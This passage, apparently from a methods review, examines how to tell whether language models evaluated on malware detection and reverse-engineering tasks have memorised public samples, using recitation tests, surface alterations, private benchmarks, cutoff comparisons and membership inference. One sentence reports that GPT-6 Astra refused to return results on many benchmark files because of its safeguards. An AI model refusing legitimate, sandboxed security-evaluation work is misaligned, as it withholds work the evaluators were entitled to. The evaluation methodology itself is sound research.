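Evertz and colleagues then looked for leakage in seven existing models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took 100 commits (recorded code changes) from PrimeVul, a dataset of vulnerabilities in well-known open-source projects. They gave each model the project's name, the commit's identifier and the first half of the programmer's message, and asked it to complete the message. They repeated the test with 100 functions. An answer counted as a match if at least 75% of the distinct words across the two texts appeared in both. No model produced a match in either test.

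Safety training might have stopped GPT-3.5 from reciting memorised text, so the team fine-tuned it on 1,000 complete commit messages to undo any such restraint, but it still reproduced nothing. They also found no pages from the projects' repositories in the web crawls that the developers of GPT-3 had listed as training data. They consider these results strong evidence that leakage is unlikely.

The result is good evidence that the models couldn't recite PrimeVul, but much weaker evidence that they hadn't trained on it. Models can't reproduce the exact wording of most of their training data. GPT-3's web crawls are also older than the models in the test, and model developers often collect code directly from GitHub.

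The difference between remembering wording and remembering facts matters even more for malware, because a detector needs only one remembered fact, such as that a certain folder name belongs to a backdoor. A model could know this and still fail to complete a sentence from the vendor's report. So although a successful recitation is strong evidence of memorisation, a failed one rules out only memory of the exact text.

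Short factual questions are a more sensitive test. The evaluator can ask which registry value an archived family writes or which commands it accepts, then ask the same questions about newer families, where the model can only guess. If the model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly for archived families and 10 of 100 for newer ones, it has clearly learned something about the archived ones. This doesn't show whether the model used that knowledge when it judged the files.

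### Which way a drop points

Evertz and colleagues sensibly prefer test data that come entirely from after the cutoff. If the data span the cutoff, they suggest comparing scores from before and after it, and if the data are older, they suggest recitation tests. However, they also write that a significant drop after the cutoff "may indicate the absence of leakage", which seems backwards, since such a drop would be a sign of leakage. The sentence remains in the version published at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

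The inference runs the other way. Leakage raises the score on archived samples and so makes a drop more likely. Suppose an evaluator thinks leakage is as likely as not, and expects a drop in 60% of tests with leakage but only 20% of tests without it, where harder samples would be the cause. After seeing a drop, the probability of leakage is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

Without a drop, the probability of leakage falls to 33%. These figures are invented, but a drop is always evidence of leakage as long as leakage makes drops more common. Evertz and colleagues may have meant that a drop shows the later data is clean. That would be reasonable, but the drop would also suggest that the earlier data had leaked.

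### Asking for the answer without the evidence

A model that gives the right answer before it has seen the file must have remembered or guessed it. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver analyses a program to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The puzzles came from two public collections, 27 from picoCTF and 61 from NYU-CTF. People have published solutions to many such puzzles.

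The team gave each model only each puzzle's description and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%), and GPT-5 produced none. Both models got at least four consecutive characters right in 25.9% of the flags. On NYU-CTF, no model produced an exact flag, and partial matches never exceeded 3.3%.

The two exact matches are hard to explain without memorisation. The partial matches are weaker evidence, because flags often contain words that hint at the puzzle's solution, and a model can guess four characters of such a word. The check also can't detect a model that has memorised the method from a published solution but not the flag. That method would help the model greatly once it had the program.

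With malware, the evaluator can give the model a file's hash, name and size and ask whether it is malicious and which family it belongs to. The test set should include benign files, newer malware and made-up hashes. If a model calls 90% of archived malware malicious but also calls 90% of the made-up hashes malicious, its verdicts are no evidence of memorisation. Family names are a better test than verdicts because they are much harder to guess, provided the file name doesn't reveal the family.

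An agent's log of its actions can also suggest memorisation, if the agent solved the task without analysing the program. Benkraouda and colleagues scored each run on eight stages of reverse engineering. Only 6% of the successful picoCTF runs included disassembling or decompiling the program, compared with 64% on NYU-CTF. The low picoCTF figure could reflect recall, but many picoCTF puzzles are easy and come with source code, so there is often nothing to decompile. A run with no logged analysis therefore deserves a closer look, but it isn't proof of memorisation.

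### Changing surface details

Benkraouda and colleagues also renamed the puzzles and reworded their descriptions without changing the task. They tested each model only on the puzzles it had solved in their original form, so every original score is 100%. The table shows how many puzzles each model still solved after the changes.

| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, reworded | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, reworded |
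|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

The team concludes that the models rely partly on surface cues but also do real analysis. Oddly, though, scores fell most on NYU-CTF, where the models had recalled almost nothing, and hardly at all on picoCTF, where they had recalled some flags.

Chance could explain much of this. Each model attempted each puzzle once, and the team reports no second run of the unchanged puzzles. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving any of 30 puzzles. It will solve about 21 at the first attempt. If it tries those 21 again, unchanged, it will solve about 15. The score falls from 100% to 70% because the team kept only the puzzles the model solved the first time. A model is less likely to repeat a success on a harder puzzle, which would explain the larger falls on NYU-CTF.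 The samples are also small, and Codex's fall of 18.8 points on renamed puzzles is three puzzles out of 16.

The remedy takes little extra work. The evaluator uses a first run to select puzzles or samples, then runs both the original and altered versions again and compares the two new scores.

Alterations can also lower a score by confusing the model. Basciano and colleagues measured this for S1Mal, their malware detector, whose language model reads a text description of each file. Rewording the question of whether the file is malware reversed 26% of the language model's verdicts on average, while repeating the question unchanged reversed 0.55%. Adding harmless import and string lines, equal to 5% of the description, cut the recall of one part of the system from 88% to 64% on 111 files. An evaluator using either change to test for memorisation could easily mistake this sensitivity for evidence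 of memorisation.

Testing the same alteration on archived and newer samples separates the effect of memorisation from ordinary confusion caused by the alteration. If renaming lowers recall by nine points on archived malware and five on newer malware, ordinary confusion probably accounts for five points and memorisation for at most the other four. Renaming still can't detect memorisation in a model that recognises the code itself.

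### What removing strings showed for S1Mal

Basciano and colleagues tested S1Mal by both removing and adding evidence. S1Mal's language model, CLM-8B, answers 32 questions about a file's behaviour and turns the file's description into an embedding (a list of numbers). Classifiers trained on labelled malware from August to October 2019 combine the answers and the embedding into a verdict. The team also built a control detector that uses the main facts from the same analysis but no language model.

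S1Mal's recall stayed roughly level over the nine test months, January to September 2020, with a statistically insignificant fall of 0.26 points a month (p = 0.754). But all nine months are years before the release of both CLM-8B (September 2026) and its base model (April 2025). Basciano and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on the samples or reports about them. The control showed no significant trend either, so a detector's recall could stay level over these months without any memory of threat reports.

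The team then tested the detector on malware from another collection, first seen between January and May 2017:

| Detector | Recall, 2020 malware | Recall, 2017 malware | Fall | AUROC, 2017 malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1Mal | 93.47% | 54.75% | 38.7 points | 0.945 |
| Control without a language model | 88.24% | 66.46% | 21.8 points | 0.950 |

S1Mal's recall fell by almost 39 points even though all the malware was old enough that the model's training data could have included text about it. If the 2017 files had come from after the training cutoff, subtracting the control's fall from S1Mal's would have suggested a memorisation bonus of 17 points. The threshold seems to have caused the fall. Both detectors still ranked most malware above most benign files, as the AUROC shows, but the threshold chosen for one collection was too strict for the other.

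To look for memorisation, Basciano and colleagues removed the quoted strings and section names from the descriptions of the 2017 malware and the benign files. In a separate run they kept only the strings. These are the results for the classifier that uses the embedding alone:

| Input | AUROC | Recall at the fixed threshold | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 0.947 | 52.6% | 1.2% |
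| Without strings and section names | 0.941 | 61.3% | 2.6% |
| Strings alone | 0.655 | Not given | Not given |

The complete S1Mal system behaved similarly, with an AUROC of 0.641 on strings alone. The team concludes that the detector decides on behavioural evidence. Certainly, distinctive strings can't have been essential to its ranking of files. (Recall rose when the strings were gone, but so did false positives, so recall alone would have been misleading here.)

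Even with these controls, a model that has read about a family could recognise it from the rest of the description, which still lists the program's capabilities and the system functions it uses, and often includes decompiled code. A small fall also doesn't show that the model ignores strings when it has them, because different parts of the description provide overlapping evidence. In another experiment, removing any one block of the shorter description made little difference to the embedding classifier.

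A score above 0.5 on strings alone also doesn't prove memorisation, because some strings, such as a command that deletes backups, look suspicious even to someone who has never seen the sample. Evertz and colleagues mention earlier work in which vulnerability detectors kept top scores even after researchers removed the structure of the code. Those detectors had learned shortcuts, which a model can do without memorising particular samples.

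The study included no malware from after the models' release, so it couldn't compare the effect of removing strings on older and newer samples. Adding newer samples would make string removal a much stronger check, since strings that help only on older malware probably appeared in the model's training data.

### Programs that have never been public

The most direct way to prevent memorisation is to test the model on programs that nobody outside the evaluation has seen. Spence and colleagues did this with SRE-Bench, which has 262 test files made by compiling 19 private programs in different ways, with and without protection against analysis. They also found that a modified version of gzip was far easier than a private compressor of realistic size.

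Four of the programs imitate malware, each in a different programming language. When activated in a sandbox, they disguise their processes, survive restarts, pretend to mine cryptocurrency, encrypt prepared files, contact a server and spread. The effects are harmless and confined to the sandbox. The model has to write a tool that removes the effects of all six behaviours without damaging legitimate files, and it gets one point for each behaviour. File names and keys change with each run, so a model can't reuse an earlier answer.

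GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72 points on these programs, compared with 2.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.19 for Claude Fable 5.1. None of the models could have read a report on the programs, so GPT-6 Astra's score is strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar malware-like code. However, the averages cover only runs that could be scored. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Astra produced a scorable result for only 181 of the 262 files, mostly because its safeguards made it refuse.

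Keeping a program secret doesn't remove every shortcut. An early version of one program contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as a readable string. A model searched the strings, found the name and used it to locate the behaviour without analysing the code. The team removed the string and now checks every build for similar mistakes.

The programs also have to stay secret, so Spence and colleagues keep them private and run tests for other researchers on request. They had a small model try to recover the details in their paper from the programs, to make sure that publishing those details gave nothing away. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet still has to send it the files and trust its developer not to train on them.

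The main drawback is that the benchmark is less realistic. Its 64 test files come from only four malware programs, so they are much less varied than 64 unrelated pieces of malware. All four programs run on Linux, while most malware in the studies above was for Windows. Experts wrote them to be solvable and safe, whereas real malware authors reuse leaked code, make mistakes and copy each other. The benchmark also measures clean-up, so it gives no recall or false positive rate to compare with a detector's.

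Comparing private programs with public malware is risky because they may differ in difficulty. On otherwise identical builds, adding protection against analysis cut Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 points to 0.32. A difference in protection between a private program and a public one could therefore produce a large gap in scores even without memorisation. Making private programs small keeps the cost down but may make them too easy, as happened with the team's 1,100-line compressor.

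### Two models, one set of samples

Another check tests an earlier and a later model from the same developer on the same malware, first described between the two models' training cutoffs. Only the later model's training data could include those descriptions. Because the files are the same, a gap between the models' scores can't come from one set of files being harder than another.

A model with a later training cutoff is usually more capable overall. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have stated cutoffs only 11 weeks apart. On SRE-Bench's private programs, which neither could have memorised, GPT-5.5 completely solved 10 of 262 files and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 80 of the 254 that could be scored. A similar improvement on public malware from those 11 weeks might be mistaken for memorisation.

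The evaluator can correct for this with malware from before both cutoffs and after both releases. In this invented example, the earlier model's cutoff is January 2025 and the later model's is January 2026:

| Malware first described | Recall, earlier model | Recall, later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, before both cutoffs | 90% | 93% | 3 points |
| Mid-2025, between the cutoffs | 86% | 93% | 7 points |
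| Late 2026, after both releases | 85% | 88% | 3 points |

The later model scores three points higher than the earlier one where both had equal access to information, and seven points higher where only the later model could have been trained on the reports. The estimated memorisation bonus is therefore 7 − 3 = 4 points. This estimate would be unreliable if the gains in the first and last rows had differed widely, because the upgrade would then have helped more on some kinds of malware than others.

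Models can also differ in how readily they flag content. Evertz and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-4 on hateful posts and measured recalls of 82%, 41% and 62%. The later versions applied a stricter definition of hate. A similar change in a malware detector would obscure a four-point bonus, so this check also needs benign files.

A controlled experiment on ordinary documents gives an idea of how well comparisons between models can work. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer publishes its training data and their order. They replaced some of the data with new documents, one chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They compared the resulting model with the developer's own, which was trained on the same data apart from the replacements.

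Training on a document once made each of its tokens (words or parts of words) about 2.2% more probable on average, after subtracting the change for its paired document, which the model had not trained on. Even with this near-perfect comparison model, individual documents were hard to identify. At a false positive rate of 1%, the basic method identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on once. A refined method, with a separate threshold for each source of documents, raised this to 31.4%. Groups of documents were easier to detect. With just 13 pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on that group.

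The number of pairs the test needs depends heavily on the comparison model. When the team used the published version from just before this training stage, the test needed 87 pairs. That version most resembles the earlier model in a comparison of cutoffs, because it lacked all the later training, not just the chosen documents.

Banaei and colleagues also found that arXiv papers neither model had trained on were about 4.3% more probable under the new model, because it had trained on more papers of that type. This was larger than the 2.3% effect of training on a particular arXiv paper. A language model trained on another year of threat reports may likewise get better at malware in general, including malware not described in its training data. The invented example accounts for this only if the last row covers similar malware.

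Repetition made individual documents easier to identify. The team could recognise most papers at the same false positive rate once the model had been trained on them between four and eight times. This suggests that widely copied reports on famous malware families are the best place to look for memorisation. The study measured the probability the model assigned to a text, not whether it answered questions correctly, and larger models may retain more after training on a text once.

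### When a membership test detects the date

Banaei and colleagues used a form of membership inference, which tries to establish whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest method checks how much probability the model assigns to the text. Threat reports from before the cutoff could get higher probabilities than later ones simply because they use more familiar words, so the difference wouldn't prove that the model was trained on them.

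Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious this problem is. They took eight datasets that researchers used to evaluate membership tests and tried to separate the training texts from the others without using the language model at all. Their methods looked only at dates or words in the text, yet did better than the best published membership test on every dataset. Four of the datasets split texts by date as follows:

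| Training texts and later texts | Measure | Best membership test | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and after the start of 2023 | Recall at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Excerpts from arXiv papers from before July 2020 and from August 2020 | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| All arXiv papers up to the cutoff and those from the month after | Recall at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
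| arXiv papers from the months just before and after the cutoff | Recall at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as papers from just one month earlier to contain "GPT-4" or a marker of a conference whose deadline fell in March. Threat reports change at least as fast, because each month brings new malware family names and vulnerability numbers.

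Other studies reached similar conclusions. *SoK* (2024) used a classifier based only on which words a text contains, and found substantial differences in all the published datasets that researchers had assembled after the model's training. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) warns that thresholds set on later texts end up testing for the passage of time. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), a popular membership test picked out held-out text as training data with an AUROC of 0.7, because it reacted to the period the text came from.

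An evaluator who wants to use membership inference should first train a simple word classifier to tell the two sets of reports apart. If the classifier does as well as the membership test, the test result is no evidence about whether the model was trained on the reports. A fairer comparison would use published and unpublished reports from the same months, and a security company might have both. Membership inference also requires the probabilities of individual words, which many commercial services don't provide.

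In the malware test, the word classifier can be trained to separate archived behaviour reports from newer ones. It will show which features differ most, such as a new version of Windows in the sandbox. The evaluator can then remove these differences before comparing the detector's scores.

### An order for a small budget

An evaluator who has already run a small test on archived and newer malware can reuse the same files for most of these checks. A sensible order starts with the cheapest:

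1. Run 50 files from each period twice more without changing anything. This shows how often the verdicts vary by chance, which every later comparison needs.
2. Ask for the family of each malware sample from its hash, file name and size, with made-up hashes mixed in. The prompts are short, so several hundred cost little. Correct names that the file name doesn't reveal are strong evidence of memorisation, and those samples should come out of the main comparison.
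3. Run both periods again without strings, including the benign files. If money is short, 100 malicious and 100 benign files from each period will reveal a large effect. A bigger fall in recall on archived malware than on newer malware is the result to look for, as long as the false positive rates haven't moved apart.
4. Add an earlier model from the same developer, if one is still available and its cutoff leaves enough malware in between. This roughly doubles the cost of the original test.
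5. Ask a security company for unpublished samples, ideally of the same age and type as the archived ones. Even 20 are worth having for a detailed look at how the model reaches its answers, though they are too few to measure a small difference in recall.

If the model names many families correctly, recitation tests can follow the second step to show how much of a report the model remembers. Membership inference is worth trying only if the model's word probabilities are available and the reports come from the same period. Writing private programs comes last. For most evaluators, asking Spence and colleagues to run the model on SRE-Bench would be far less work than building their own benchmark.
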